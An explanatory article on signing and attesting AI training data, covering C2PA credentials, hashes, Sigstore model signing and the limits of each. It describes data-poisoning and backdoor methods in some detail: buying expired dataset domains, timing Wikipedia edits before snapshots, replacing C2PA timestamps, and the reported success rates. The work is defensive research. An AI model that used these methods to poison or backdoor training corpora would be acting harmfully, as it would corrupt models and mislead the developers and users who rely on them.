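# Signing and Attestation of Documents Used to Train AI Models

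## How documents reach a training corpus and what a signature proves

Signing and attestation of training data record where an AI model's training documents came from and what happened to them before training, in a form outsiders can check. A language model learns from a training corpus, which now contains billions of documents, most of them from the open web. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model released with its training data, counts 3.87 billion documents in the main training mix, with web pages supplying 76 per cent of the text. Developers usually cannot find out who wrote such pages or whether anyone changed them before training. Web text comes with very little provenance, which is the record of who made a document, when, and what anyone has done to it since.

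One reason to care is data poisoning, which means placing or altering training documents to change how the trained model behaves. The poisoner may want a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, so ordinary testing will probably miss it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier attacks that worked with as little as 0.001 per cent of the data. A few hundred documents can be enough to poison a language model.

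### One article's route

Suppose a small clinic puts a short article about minor burns on its website. A nurse wrote it, and the main advice is to hold the burn under cool running water for 20 minutes.

Anyone with the site's password can edit the page before an AI developer sees it, and so can an intruder or the hosting company. The clinic also only rents its domain name. Carlini and colleagues point out that these leases are short, so if the clinic closes and stops paying, a stranger can buy the name and put anything at the old address.

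The next step is a crawler, a program that requests pages and saves what the servers return. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes its crawls for anyone to use. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), two weeks of crawling that month produced 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. The archive keeps each page with its web address and the time of the visit, but it includes the nurse's name only if the name appeared on the page.

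Common Crawl distributes a snapshot, a stored copy of what its crawler received. Because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, the maintainers of many image datasets publish only an index, a list of web addresses from which each user downloads the content. A developer may therefore get different content from the same address than the maintainer did. Carlini and colleagues call the deliberate exploitation of this difference split-view poisoning. The difference can arise before an index is even published. COYO-700M, an index of captioned images, took nearly a year to collect, and some of its domains had already expired on the day of its release.

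A snapshot closes that gap, but it also preserves whatever was on the page when it was visited. Wikipedia's official snapshots go through the articles in a predictable order, and a vandal who knows the order can edit an article shortly before its turn. Editors may repair the live page within minutes, but the vandalized version stays in the snapshot that developers train on.

Then software separates the readable text from the page's markup, menus and scripts. This step changes the document even when nobody intends harm. *AICC* (2025) compares two corpora built with different extractors and identical filters. One contains 372 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read) and the other 317 billion. Extraction also removes much of the remaining information about the article's origin. A byline or a "last reviewed" date at the foot of the page can disappear along with the menus, and a comparison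 in *CORTEX* (2026) lists four well-known corpora, FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC, whose pipelines do not extract page metadata such as the publication date. The web address may survive in a field beside the text.

Filtering and deduplication follow, in an order that varies by developer. *Olmo 3* gives the fullest count. Its team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases and removed spam and adult sites, pages of unsuitable length, repetitive text and pages without English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies reduced the number to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies reduced it to 9.8 billion. Finally, the team cut long strings of text that recur across documents.

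Deduplication affects provenance in ways its designers probably did not have in mind. When a dozen sites carry identical text, the choice of which copy to keep determines which web address stays attached to it. With near-copies, the choice also determines the wording. The Olmo team keeps the most recently crawled version in each cluster. In principle, then, if another site copies the burns article and changes 20 minutes to 2, and the crawler reaches that copy after its last visit to the clinic's site, the altered version survives.

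Developers then choose which of the remaining documents go into the final mix. The Olmo team sorts documents by topic and quality score, which a classifier assigns from the text. 3.15 billion web documents passed the filtering and selection, about one in eighty of the starting number, though many of those removed came from repeat visits to the same pages. The nearest thing to a check on the source is the blocklist of web addresses. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on another developer's model, describes a filter for known malicious domains, but a clinic's old domain that changed hands last month would probably not be on such a list. Training then uses the text to make small adjustments to the model's numerical weights, which contain no list of the documents used.

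### Hashes, signatures, certificates and logs

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The common function SHA-256 turns a file of any size, such as the burns article, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing "20" to "2" in the article produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second article with the same hash. Corpus builders already use hashes to find duplicates. *CuraWeb* (2026), a corpus drawn from twelve years of Common Crawl, used SHA-256 to reduce 184.9 billion raw documents to 41.4 billion unique ones. Removing duplicates only requires comparing documents with one another, but checking integrity, the property that data has not changed since a given moment, requires a trustworthy earlier hash. If the clinic only posts a hash on its website, an intruder who changes the article can change the hash too.

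A digital signature solves this problem. The clinic generates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. It computes the signature from the secret key and the hash of the article, s = Sign(secret key, H(article)). Anyone can then run Verify(public key, H(article), s), which returns yes or no. Without the secret key, an intruder who alters the article cannot produce a signature that passes this check.

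The signature shows which key was used to sign the article, but a key is only a long number. To connect it with the clinic, a crawler needs a certificate, which is a signed statement by an issuer that the key belongs to a named person, organisation or product. How much the certificate proves depends on what the issuer checked. Website certificates often establish only that the holder controls the domain, so someone who buys an expired domain can get one. Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains from ten datasets for their measurements and obtained valid certificates for all of them.

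Like a web browser, the checking program also needs a trust list, the list of issuers it accepts. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA, 2025), an industry group that writes a standard for signed records of a file's origin and edits, set up its own list and admits issuers that meet its certificate policy. If the clinic bought its certificate from an issuer outside the list, the program will not trust the signature, even if it is mathematically valid. Certificates also expire, so C2PA uses a timestamp from a trusted third party to show that the signature existed while the certificate was still valid. These timestamps matter for corpora that reach back to 2013, as *CuraWeb* does.

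An attestation is a signed statement about how something was made. One covering the clinic's article might record that a certain build system, running a certain version of the extraction software, took the crawl file with this hash and produced the text file with that hash. A transparency log is a public record in which anyone can see new entries and nobody can remove or alter an entry unnoticed. If issuers have to log their certificates, the clinic can discover that someone else has obtained one in its name. Carlini and colleagues want similar logs for datasets, so that a maintainer, or someone who has broken into the maintainer's systems, cannot quietly give different versions to different users. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends logging the hashes of a training dataset before training begins, which would stop a developer from rewriting the record afterwards.

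### Four questions about a signed article

People who discuss signed data often run together four different questions. Are the bytes unchanged? Who approved them? Who wrote them? Are they true?

A valid signature is strong evidence that a document's bytes have not changed, but only since signing. If an intruder altered the article on Monday and the clinic's website software signed it on Tuesday, the signature protects the altered text.

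A signature answers the question about approval less completely, because somebody may have stolen the key, or the key may belong to a product rather than the clinic. C2PA explains that in the content credentials standard, the software or hardware that performed an operation signs with its own key, and the core standard leaves the identity of people and organisations to optional extensions.

A signature doesn't show who wrote a document. The clinic's key produces the same kind of signature whether the nurse wrote the article, a chatbot did, or somebody copied it from a hospital. A signer can add a statement naming the author, but the signature then shows only that the signer made that statement. False content can also carry a valid signature, as an article that recommends butter for burns could. C2PA states that provenance information alone cannot show whether content is accurate.

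Approval still has some value as evidence. A developer who has good reason to trust the clinic can extend some of that trust to whatever the clinic has signed, but that reason has to come from outside the cryptography.

### Why HTTPS leaves no lasting proof

The crawler's copy of the article includes no proof of where it came from, even though most websites already use HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, and their servers hold certificates. The reason is a design choice in TLS, the protocol underneath HTTPS.

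When the crawler connects, the clinic's server uses a signature to show that it holds the key named in the certificate. The two machines then agree on shared secret keys, which protect the traffic from that point on. Each message carries a code computed from its content and a shared key. Because only the two machines know that key and the crawler did not send the message itself, the crawler can verify that the article came from the clinic's server and that nobody changed it on the way.

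A third party cannot reason like that, because the crawler knows the key too and could have invented the article afterwards and computed a matching code. Ritzdorf, Wüst and colleagues (2018) point out in *TLS-N* that the sender can also later deny having sent the message. The missing property is called non-repudiation. A developer who downloads a Common Crawl file two years later is such a third party, and has to trust Common Crawl about what the clinic's server returned.

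Ritzdorf and colleagues addressed this with an extension to TLS in which the server keeps a running hash of the session and signs it on request. Their prototype added little overhead, less than 1.5 milliseconds per request for responses of up to 10 kilobytes. But the server has to support the extension, and a clinic with an off-the-shelf website can't arrange that. *WACZ Signing and Verification*, Webrecorder's draft specification for signed web archives, treats proof of what a server sent as impossible under existing web standards and relies on the archiver's signature instead.

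### Where a signature can go

The publisher is the first party that can sign a document. If the clinic signs the article before any crawler arrives, neither a buyer of the expired domain nor a dishonest archive can forge the clinic's approval. Signing does not protect against the clinic's own mistakes or a break-in that reaches the signing key. The signature also won't match the extracted text, because it covers the exact bytes the clinic signed and extraction changes them. Under the C2PA scheme, the signed record for a web page sits in a script or link element, according to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. Extraction software throws away that sort of material, so a developer would have to check the signature on the raw page and record the result.

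A crawler or dataset maintainer can sign instead. In Webrecorder's scheme, the archive includes a manifest with the hash of every file, and the archiver signs the manifest's hash with a key certified for its own domain. A timestamp server countersigns, and a checker confirms that the stated creation time is within ten minutes of the timestamp. Index maintainers can more simply publish a hash of each item. Neither method requires the clinic to do anything, which is a large practical advantage when 40 million hosts are involved. However, the signature covers only the archiver's account of what it received. If the burns article was already wrong when it was crawled, the archive preserves the error, and a dishonest archiver can sign a false record.

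The last place is inside the developer's pipeline. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed claims that record the hashes of the datasets, the rules for sampling from them, the training code and the software environment, and tie these to the hash of the finished model file. Later swapping the filtered corpus for another, or passing off a different model under the same name, would produce a mismatch. The claims don't protect anything upstream, since a poisoned article with a correctly recorded hash would still pass. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which develops mathematical proofs that a training run followed its stated procedure, concedes that verification "is hollow without credible claims about the *data*".

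The three could in principle form a chain, in which the pipeline verifies the clinic's signature on the archived page, extracts the text, and signs a statement linking the two hashes. All three parties would have to take part, and people who want better control over training data disagree about whether the chain is worth building and where to begin. Supporters of publisher signing want sources such as the clinic to sign their own documents, so that there is evidence of origin before anyone copies them. People from software security would rather sign datasets and the pipelines that build them, because far fewer organisations would have to change what they do. Others would choose sources by reputation, using links, account age or domain rank, which developers can check today without the clinic's help. Advocates of dataset cards ask the people who assemble a corpus to publish its sources, methods,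 licence and limits, whether or not anything in it is signed. Critics of all these approaches argue that origin is a poor guide to content, and that developers should inspect the text and the trained model instead.

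## The case for publishers signing their own documents

When a clinic publishes an article about burns, only the clinic knows that a nurse wrote it and when she finished it. Anyone who handles the article later can only report what they received. Supporters of publisher signing conclude that creators should record a document's origin when they create it, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later.

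C2PA wants signing to be voluntary and worldwide, in one format that any program can read. By January 2025 its steering committee included Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Content Credentials* (2025), in which the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts recommended the standard. The agencies say a publisher can add a credential when a device captures the content, during editing, or just before publication. For scientific images, they would prefer the microscope to add it, but they encourage organisations to start wherever they can.

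The paper is mostly about pictures and video. On AI training, the agencies worry mainly about model collapse, the decline in quality when models learn from the output of earlier models, and they advise organisations to look closely at where training data comes from. They add that a credential can carry a "do not train" tag and that provenance makes public data collections harder to manipulate. They think detecting synthetic content after the fact will probably remain necessary but will always be a "cat and mouse game".

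The agencies' argument about impersonation also applies well to web text. If a public figure signs everything they release, an unsigned video of them becomes easier to dismiss. Similarly, a developer who has collected signed articles from the clinic for three years would have a reason to question an unsigned one. Signatures would also help deduplication software choose between copies, since an altered copy of the burns article cannot carry the clinic's valid signature. A crawler's signature can't do this, because the crawler signs pages after the copies have been made.

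### From assertions to a signature

Version 2.3 of the C2PA technical specification (C2PA, 2026) sets out what should happen when the nurse presses "publish" if the clinic's website software supports content credentials.

The software first writes a set of assertions, which are labelled statements about the article. One lists actions, such as creating the article or opening an existing one, and can record that a generative model produced the text. Another, called the hard binding, ties the credential to the content by storing a hash of the file. The credential often sits inside the file, and a file can't practically contain its own hash, so the software leaves the credential's bytes out of the hash. C2PA calls these bytes an exclusion range.

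Next the software hashes every assertion, lists the hashes in a structure called the claim, and signs the claim. With assertions a₁ to aₙ:

claim = [H(a₁), H(a₂), …, H(aₙ)]

s = Sign(secret key, claim)

If an intruder changes "20" to "2" in the article, the article's hash no longer matches the one in the hard binding. Updating the hard binding means that assertion's hash no longer matches the one in the claim, and updating the claim invalidates the signature. The assertions, claim and signature together make up a manifest, the technical name for a content credential.

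The software can also send a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority, which signs it together with the current time. Without this timestamp, the credential is no longer valid once the certificate expires.

If a colleague revises the article a year later, the editing software creates a new manifest that lists the old version as an ingredient. The software must check the ingredient's credential and record the result. The older manifests stay with the file as a history, but only the newest contains a hash of the current text. Later editors may remove some earlier assertions, for example to protect someone's privacy, but they must declare the removal. They cannot reword assertions or remove the list of actions or the hard binding.

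A checking program, which C2PA calls a validator, recomputes the hashes and verifies the signature and timestamp. It also checks whether the chain of certificates leads from the signer to an issuer on a trust list. C2PA calls a manifest "valid" if it is intact and signed with an in-date certificate, and "trusted" if the certificate's issuer is also on a trust list. C2PA's own trust list covers issuers that certify hardware and software products. Validators may add other lists, and users may keep a private address book of individual certificates they trust.

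The address book could be useful for training data. A developer could vet 500 medical publishers, add their certificates to it, and accept their signatures even if none of the certificates came from an issuer on C2PA's list.

### The tool's signature and the publisher's name

A manifest that passes a check against C2PA's own list is therefore evidence only about the product that created it. For the burns article, that product might be a publishing plug-in that spam sites also use.

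C2PA deliberately removed the places for people and organisations from the standard's core record in version 2.0, released in January 2024. That version also introduced the trust list for hardware and software. It removed the assertion about training and data mining, so the "do not train" tag now also depends on a separate specification.

The creator's name is now an optional addition to a credential. *Identity Assertion*, a companion specification from the Creator Assertions Working Group, defines an assertion that lets a person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and bind it to content produced by or for them. The clinic could use this to put its name to the article, and an author with reasons to stay anonymous could leave it out. C2PA's security guidance explains that the reliability of such a name depends on the identity scheme the creator chose. A developer therefore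 has to judge the tool and the name separately. The name probably matters more for choosing training documents, but a fully conforming credential can omit it.

### Credentials in web pages, code and plain text

Unlike an image file, a plain text file has no slots for extra data, only its characters. In 2025, the NSA and its partners described text as the least tested medium for credentials. Version 2.4 of the C2PA standard, from April 2026, has three ways to attach a manifest to text. A reference library on PyPI, the public index of Python software, implements all three. Its maintainer, Encypher, wrote C2PA's text specification and sells signing services based on it.

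A web page can hold its manifest in a script element or use a link element to point to a separate file. Encypher's documentation marks the link as the preferred option. This keeps the page small, but a crawler that collects training data by saving only the page gets a pointer and no signature. If the clinic closes before anyone follows the pointer, the proof may disappear with its website. With either option, the hash covers the page's code as well as the article, so a site that changes its menus has to sign the page again.

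For source code, configuration files and Markdown, the software puts a marked block inside a comment or at the top of the file, containing either a link to the manifest or the manifest itself. Another library, *c2pa-structured-text*, lists suitable comment styles for Python, JavaScript, SQL, CSS and WebVTT subtitles. The hash covers the raw bytes, so a program that converts line endings will invalidate it. But a developer who keeps code files exactly as published also keeps the credentials attached to them, which makes code the easiest kind of text to sign for training purposes.

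Plain text has no comments to put a manifest in, so the software writes it in variation selectors. These are invisible Unicode characters that normally choose between forms of the preceding character, such as the black-and-white and colour versions of a symbol. Unicode has 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so the software can write each byte of the manifest as one selector. It adds the selectors to the end of the text, and they survive copying and pasting.

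The disadvantage is size. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for web text, 16 of the selectors take three bytes each and the other 240 take four. If all byte values are equally common in the manifest, the average is

(16 × 3 + 240 × 4) / 256 = 1,008 / 256 ≈ 3.94

bytes of text for each byte of manifest. A manifest of 5,000 bytes would add nearly 20,000 invisible bytes to the burns article, which at 600 words has perhaps 3,600 visible ones. The documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a library for this method, points out that the specification reserves it for cases where nothing else is feasible.

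Standards for signing web text are very new. C2PA announced support for plain text documents with version 2.3, released around the start of 2026, and dedicated methods for web pages and structured text followed in April. Publishers could already keep a manifest in a separate file, and formats such as PDF had their own methods, but ordinary web pages had no standard place for a credential. Probably very little web text carries one as a result. In a corpus like CuraWeb, which draws on twelve years of crawls, the share must be close to zero, and it will stay low for years even if many publishers start signing now.

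### What cleaning does to a signed article

Suppose the clinic publishes the burns article as plain text with its invisible manifest, and a developer runs it through a pipeline. To check the hard binding, a validator removes the run of selectors, converts the remaining text to a standard form called NFC, and hashes the result. NFC determines, for example, whether "é" is encoded as one character or two. Because the validator applies NFC anyway, a pipeline that has already applied it doesn't break the binding.

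Routine text processing can also remove or invalidate a manifest stored in an article as invisible characters. Developers have good reasons to delete such characters, which can hide material from human reviewers, but deleting them removes the entire manifest and makes the article look unsigned. A filter that keeps the invisible characters but straightens curly quotation marks, or replaces non-breaking spaces with ordinary ones, leaves a manifest that no longer matches the text, so the article looks as if someone tampered with it. Splitting a long document leaves the manifest attached to the last piece, which doesn't match it. If software joins two signed articles into one file, the validator finds two manifests and reports an error.

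A false sign of tampering is worse than a missing manifest, because the validator cannot tell whether a cleaning filter or a forger changed the text. For example, Olmo 3's removal of recurring strings would invalidate the signature on every signed article that ends with a standard medical disclaimer. A developer can avoid this by checking signatures before any cleaning, but other people then have only the developer's word that the check succeeded.

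C2PA also allows a looser connection, called a soft binding, which uses a watermark or a fingerprint that tolerates small changes. The NSA paper recommends adding both, so that someone who finds a copy without its credential can look up the original in a database. This would help a developer trace a cleaned or stripped copy of the burns article back to the clinic. But a fingerprint that ignores small changes would probably not distinguish a version that says "20 minutes" from one that says "2 minutes". A match could show where the text came from, but not whether the clinic's advice had been changed.

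An attacker can delete the entire manifest, and C2PA states that its design does not protect against this. As long as nearly all web text is unsigned, an article without a signature attracts no suspicion.

### The objection from Unicode specialists

The plain-text method also has critics among the people who maintain Unicode, the standard for encoding text. Constable and Hadley (2026) raised it with the Unicode Technical Committee in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, objecting that C2PA uses valid characters in a way the standard doesn't permit. Unicode has binding rules about which sequences of variation selectors have a meaning, and a long run that encodes a manifest breaks them. They admit, though, that the relevant chapter doesn't explicitly mention conformance, and they ask whether the standard is clear enough.

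In 2025 the Unicode committee considered a proposal for two control characters that would declare AI involvement in a text. It generally agreed with reviewers who thought such information belonged in a higher layer, such as HTML. The reviewers warned that invisible control characters can break searching and display, and noted that Unicode had already deprecated or abandoned several earlier attempts, including invisible language tags.

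Constable and Hadley concede that this argument doesn't fully work against C2PA, whose design is unlikely to disturb search or display. The practical danger for provenance is that developers of text software have little reason to preserve these sequences if Unicode gives them no meaning, so a manifest may be lost when text moves between programs. The objection doesn't apply to the methods for web pages and code, which would cover much of a typical corpus.

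### Golaszewski's security analysis

A more serious challenge to the core of the standard comes from *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026). The team examined version 2.2 of the specification, several validators, and version 0.1 of the programme that certifies products. Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member works at the NSA, which led the 2025 paper in favour of credentials. Their study includes the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols. In such an analysis, researchers describe a protocol mathematically and look for ways an attacker could leave the two parties with different beliefs.

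The team judged C2PA against five goals and concluded that it fails all of them. Only two are C2PA's own stated goals, that validators can detect tampering with the claim and with file bytes outside the exclusion range. The researchers added three that they consider essential for any such system: the signer and the validator should agree on the time of signing, validators should agree with one another, and validators should be able to detect a change to any byte.

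The revocation failure affects every goal. When a thief steals a signing key, the issuer is supposed to revoke the certificate. C2PA lets the signer attach a recent statement from the issuer that the certificate is still good. Without one, the validator may choose whether to query the issuer. The query is optional for privacy reasons, since it can reveal which file somebody is looking at. C2PA also forbids signing software from using revocation lists because downloading an issuer's whole list can be slow. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that lists protect privacy much better than queries do. Their argument is especially strong for training data, because a developer could download each list once and check millions of documents against it.

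Adam Horshack demonstrated how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. When the researchers checked an image signed this way months later, Adobe's inspection tool reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit, another conforming validator, reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

The Nikon case also weakens the argument for signing at the moment of creation, because the camera used its genuine key to sign an image of a scene it had never photographed. A website plug-in has much the same weakness, since it will sign any text submitted by someone with the clinic's password.

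Timestamps have a different weakness. The time-stamping authority signs a hash of the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the timestamp, so anyone can replace the timestamp. The researchers changed the date on an image this way, and the validator gave no warning. An honest authority stamps only the current time, so a replacement should make a document look newer than it is. A developer who wants text from before chatbots became common could lose some genuine documents as a result, but would be less likely to let in recent ones.

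The researchers also exploited the exclusion range, where Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores a photograph's location so that users can remove it later for privacy. They inserted a false location, and a conforming validator displayed it without a warning. They found that credentials sometimes expire within months. An image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. The certification programme did not catch such problems because it relies largely on what companies report about their own products and does not examine source code.

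C2PA has fixed part of this. Golaszewski and colleagues credit version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro with adopting some of their suggestions, but say that version 2.4 addresses none of their concerns. Their study blamed some of the contradictory results on missing version numbers, and version 2.3 now lets signing software declare which version of the specification it followed. Asking the issuer about revocation is still optional in that version. The NSA paper had praised C2PA for promptly correcting flaws, such as early validators trusting certificates that people had issued to themselves. Version 2.4 is a less encouraging example, although it appeared in the same month as the study.

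The study deals mainly with images and with tools that display results to the public. A developer building a corpus can write stricter rules for its own validator. It could always check for revocation, refuse any document whose excluded bytes contain more than the credential, and record the result at the time of the crawl, before certificates expire. Those rules would address much of what the researchers found. They would not protect against a stolen key that nobody has reported or a tool that signs false input, and a poisoner would look for those weaknesses.

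### Marks on AI-written text

Credentials can also record that a machine wrote something, and publishers and AI companies may have less choice about this use. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which Constable and Hadley quote, requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable format so that others can detect it as artificial. The Unicode paper and the NSA paper both gave August 2026 as the date for this requirement. C2PA's format is one way to comply, since its list of source types includes output from a trained model.

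For a corpus builder worried about model collapse, a valid mark is easy to check and fairly strong evidence of a document's origin. Software can search raw pages for the mark and set the marked documents aside, without guessing from the style of the prose.

A missing mark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Retyping or rewording a chatbot's answer removes the mark, and someone who runs an openly available model at home can switch the marking off. People who want to pass off machine-written text as human have the strongest reasons to do this, so marked text will come disproportionately from people with nothing to hide. Coverage will be patchy even among honest users, because much chatbot output is copied as plain text, where the law is least settled. Constable and Hadley suspected that regulators might expect a mark even in a .txt file, while Unicode specialists would tend to read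 the article as covering structured formats such as PDF and HTML. They reported that Microsoft, a member of C2PA's steering committee, would argue for excluding plain text from enforcement.

Marks of AI output can also lead developers to discard human writing. A person who wanted to keep the burns article out of future models could paste it into a chatbot, ask for an exact repetition, and spread the result. Each copy would carry a genuine mark of AI output, and a filter that dropped every matching text might drop the nurse's original too. A careful developer would compare dates before discarding anything, which is another reason to want timestamps that nobody can replace.

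### Credentials for whole datasets

C2PA does not expect every document in a corpus to arrive signed. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to apply the C2PA format to a whole dataset. If the dataset is a single file, the maintainer hashes it and signs a manifest containing the hash. Dataset files usually have no place for a manifest, so the maintainer puts it in a separate "sidecar" file that gives the dataset's address.

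If the dataset consists of many files, a top-level manifest can name each one as an ingredient, along with any credential the file already has. The maintainer can also use a collection hash, which is a list of addresses with a hash for each. C2PA recommends covering the training, test and evaluation portions separately, because an attacker can do damage by moving documents between them or changing their order in training. For the 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's main mix, the hashes alone would take up about 124 gigabytes at 32 bytes each, so a maintainer would probably sign files that each hold many documents.

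C2PA says the hash can verify that a dataset "has not been modified by a data poisoning attack". This is true only of changes made after the maintainer signed the dataset.

But the same document defines poisoning more broadly, to include adding malicious data to a training set, which a hash taken afterwards cannot reveal. Signed ingredients would narrow this gap if the maintainer accepted only documents from publishers it had reason to trust, but little web text will meet that standard for some time. For now, a dataset credential mainly protects data on its way from the maintainer to the developer who trains on it. Software engineers have spent years securing a very similar path, from the people who write a program to the people who install it.

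## The case for signing datasets and the pipelines that build them

Companies rarely read the code of the programs they install, so they rely on knowing who published a program, what went into it, and whether anyone could have replaced it on the way. Google's open source security team argues that users of AI models need the same knowledge. The team compares training to a software "build", which turns source code into a finished program, and training data to a "dependency", an outside component that the build uses. Attackers can attack both processes at the same points, so the team proposes the same defences. Signatures would show that nobody has replaced the finished model, and attestations would show how the developer produced it.

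The team thinks looking at the finished model is not enough. It compares searching a model for planted behaviour to taking a program apart in search of malware. Good records also let developers look up which models they need to retrain if a flaw turns up in training software.

Google wants to use SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a graded standard for attesting how software was built, for AI. The team says SLSA needs no special extension for this, but admits that the standard needs more work before it can describe datasets properly. The best evidence of a problem also comes from datasets.

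### Buying expired domains

Most research on data poisoning before 2023 assumed an attacker who could already alter the training data. Carlini and colleagues asked how someone with little money and no inside knowledge could gain that ability. Their split-view attack works on datasets that are lists of web addresses, because anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later users download.

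To measure the danger, the researchers looked up every domain in ten image datasets from two locations, in both May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also listed it for sale. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01 per cent of the images in each dataset for $60 a year. The oldest datasets were the most exposed. Expired domains hosted 6.5 per cent of the images in PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, but only 0.3 per cent of those in LAION-2B-en, which dates from 2022.

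The attack only affects people who download a dataset after the domain changes hands. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 per cent of that dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests. Even by this strict rule, they found more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their server answered every request with "not found", so nobody received altered images.

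They also tested on their own machines whether so little poison would work. They replaced 1,000 images (0.00025 per cent) in a copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image in 60 per cent of attempts. A version meant to get a harmless image flagged as unsafe worked more than 90 per cent of the time.

The team searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out this attack and found none. The experiments concern images, and stored copies of web pages, such as Common Crawl's, are safe from it.

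### Editing Wikipedia at the right minute

Stored copies are open to a different attack, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. At the time of their study, the software that makes snapshots of English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several copies of the program worked in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in order. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, publishes live progress reports, so an attacker knows when a snapshot starts. The time at which it will reach a given article is then roughly

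t ≈ t₀ + (t′ − t₀′)

Here t₀ is the start time of the current snapshot, t₀′ is the start time of the previous one, and t′ is when the previous one reached the article. If the previous snapshot reached "Burn" five hours after it started, the current one will probably do the same. These predictions were usually right to within about 30 minutes.

An attacker has to edit an article just before the snapshot is taken, so that editors don't have time to undo the change. Carlini and colleagues compared predicted snapshot times with 18 months of records on how fast editors undo bad edits. Without making any edits themselves, they estimated that a well-timed attacker could get malicious text into 6.5 per cent of the articles in a snapshot.

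In practice, limits on each user's edit rate and bans on suspicious accounts would keep an attacker well below 6.5 per cent. But the estimate allows only one attempt per article, and a determined attacker could try again. Of the 35 other language editions in the study, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. Across all the editions, the median estimate was 8.2 per cent and the highest was 25.3 per cent. These figures are more worrying because models for smaller languages often depend more heavily on Wikipedia.

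### The price of hashes and delays

A dataset's maintainer can defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a SHA-256 hash of each item next to its address and having the download program discard anything that doesn't match. This prevents the attack but also discards many harmless files. Carlini and colleagues tried it on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images from 2018. In 2023, websites still hosted 2.9 million of the images, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize images or save them in a new format, which changes the hash. Strict checking would therefore have discarded 1.8 million images, or 62 per cent of those still online.

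A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would save most of these images. But attackers can make a poisoned image that matches the perceptual hash of a clean one, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider it a real defence. Web pages would probably fail a strict check even more often than images. Where copyright and cost allow, this is a good reason to distribute stored text with its hashes instead of web addresses.

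For Wikipedia, they suggested taking the articles in random order. Editors need about 2.5 hours on average to notice vandalism. If the snapshot took 24 hours and its order was unpredictable, the protected share of articles would be

1 − 2.5 / 24 ≈ 0.90

Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Editors undo about half of all bad edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so the delay would leave a fifth as much vandalism. Neither measure would catch a change that editors don't recognise as vandalism, such as a slightly wrong cooling time in an article on burns. Common Crawl is harder to protect, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with and no editor to repair it.

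Maintainers took up part of this advice. Before the study, only PubFig and another face dataset, FaceScrub, came with cryptographic hashes, and most of the popular download scripts ignored them. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, came without hashes. Adding hashes takes a maintainer very little work, so the omission suggests that many dataset builders don't think about this kind of attack.

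### From signed models to signed datasets

A hash is only as reliable as the place where people find it, which is why maintainers would want to sign their hashes. Software developers long avoided signing because they had to guard a secret key for years and replace it after a theft. Sigstore, a free set of tools and services, removes most of that work. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how it signs a model:

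1. The training program obtains a token from a login service that confirms its identity, such as a developer's account or a particular automated job.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate for that identity. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model.
3. The program signs the model and records the signature and certificate in a public transparency log.
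4. Users check the signature against the log, which they can still do after the certificate has expired.

Attackers have no long-lived key to steal, and a company can watch the log for unauthorised signatures in its name. But *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the log records who signed a file, not which site distributed it.

In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that also hosts Sigstore, published a format for signing a whole AI release at once. The signing program hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signature is stored in a separate file, so the release doesn't need repackaging. The manifest can include datasets as well as the model's weights and settings. Companies that don't want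 to use Sigstore can sign with their own certificates.

Covering a whole release with one signature closes a common security gap. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when developers sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave templates and settings unsigned. Signing the complete release stops the attack, but publishers rarely do this on open model hubs, the websites where developers share models. Datasets have a similar weakness. If a maintainer signs the text files but not the recipe for mixing them, an intruder could change the recipe so that a model is trained on a few bad documents hundreds of times.

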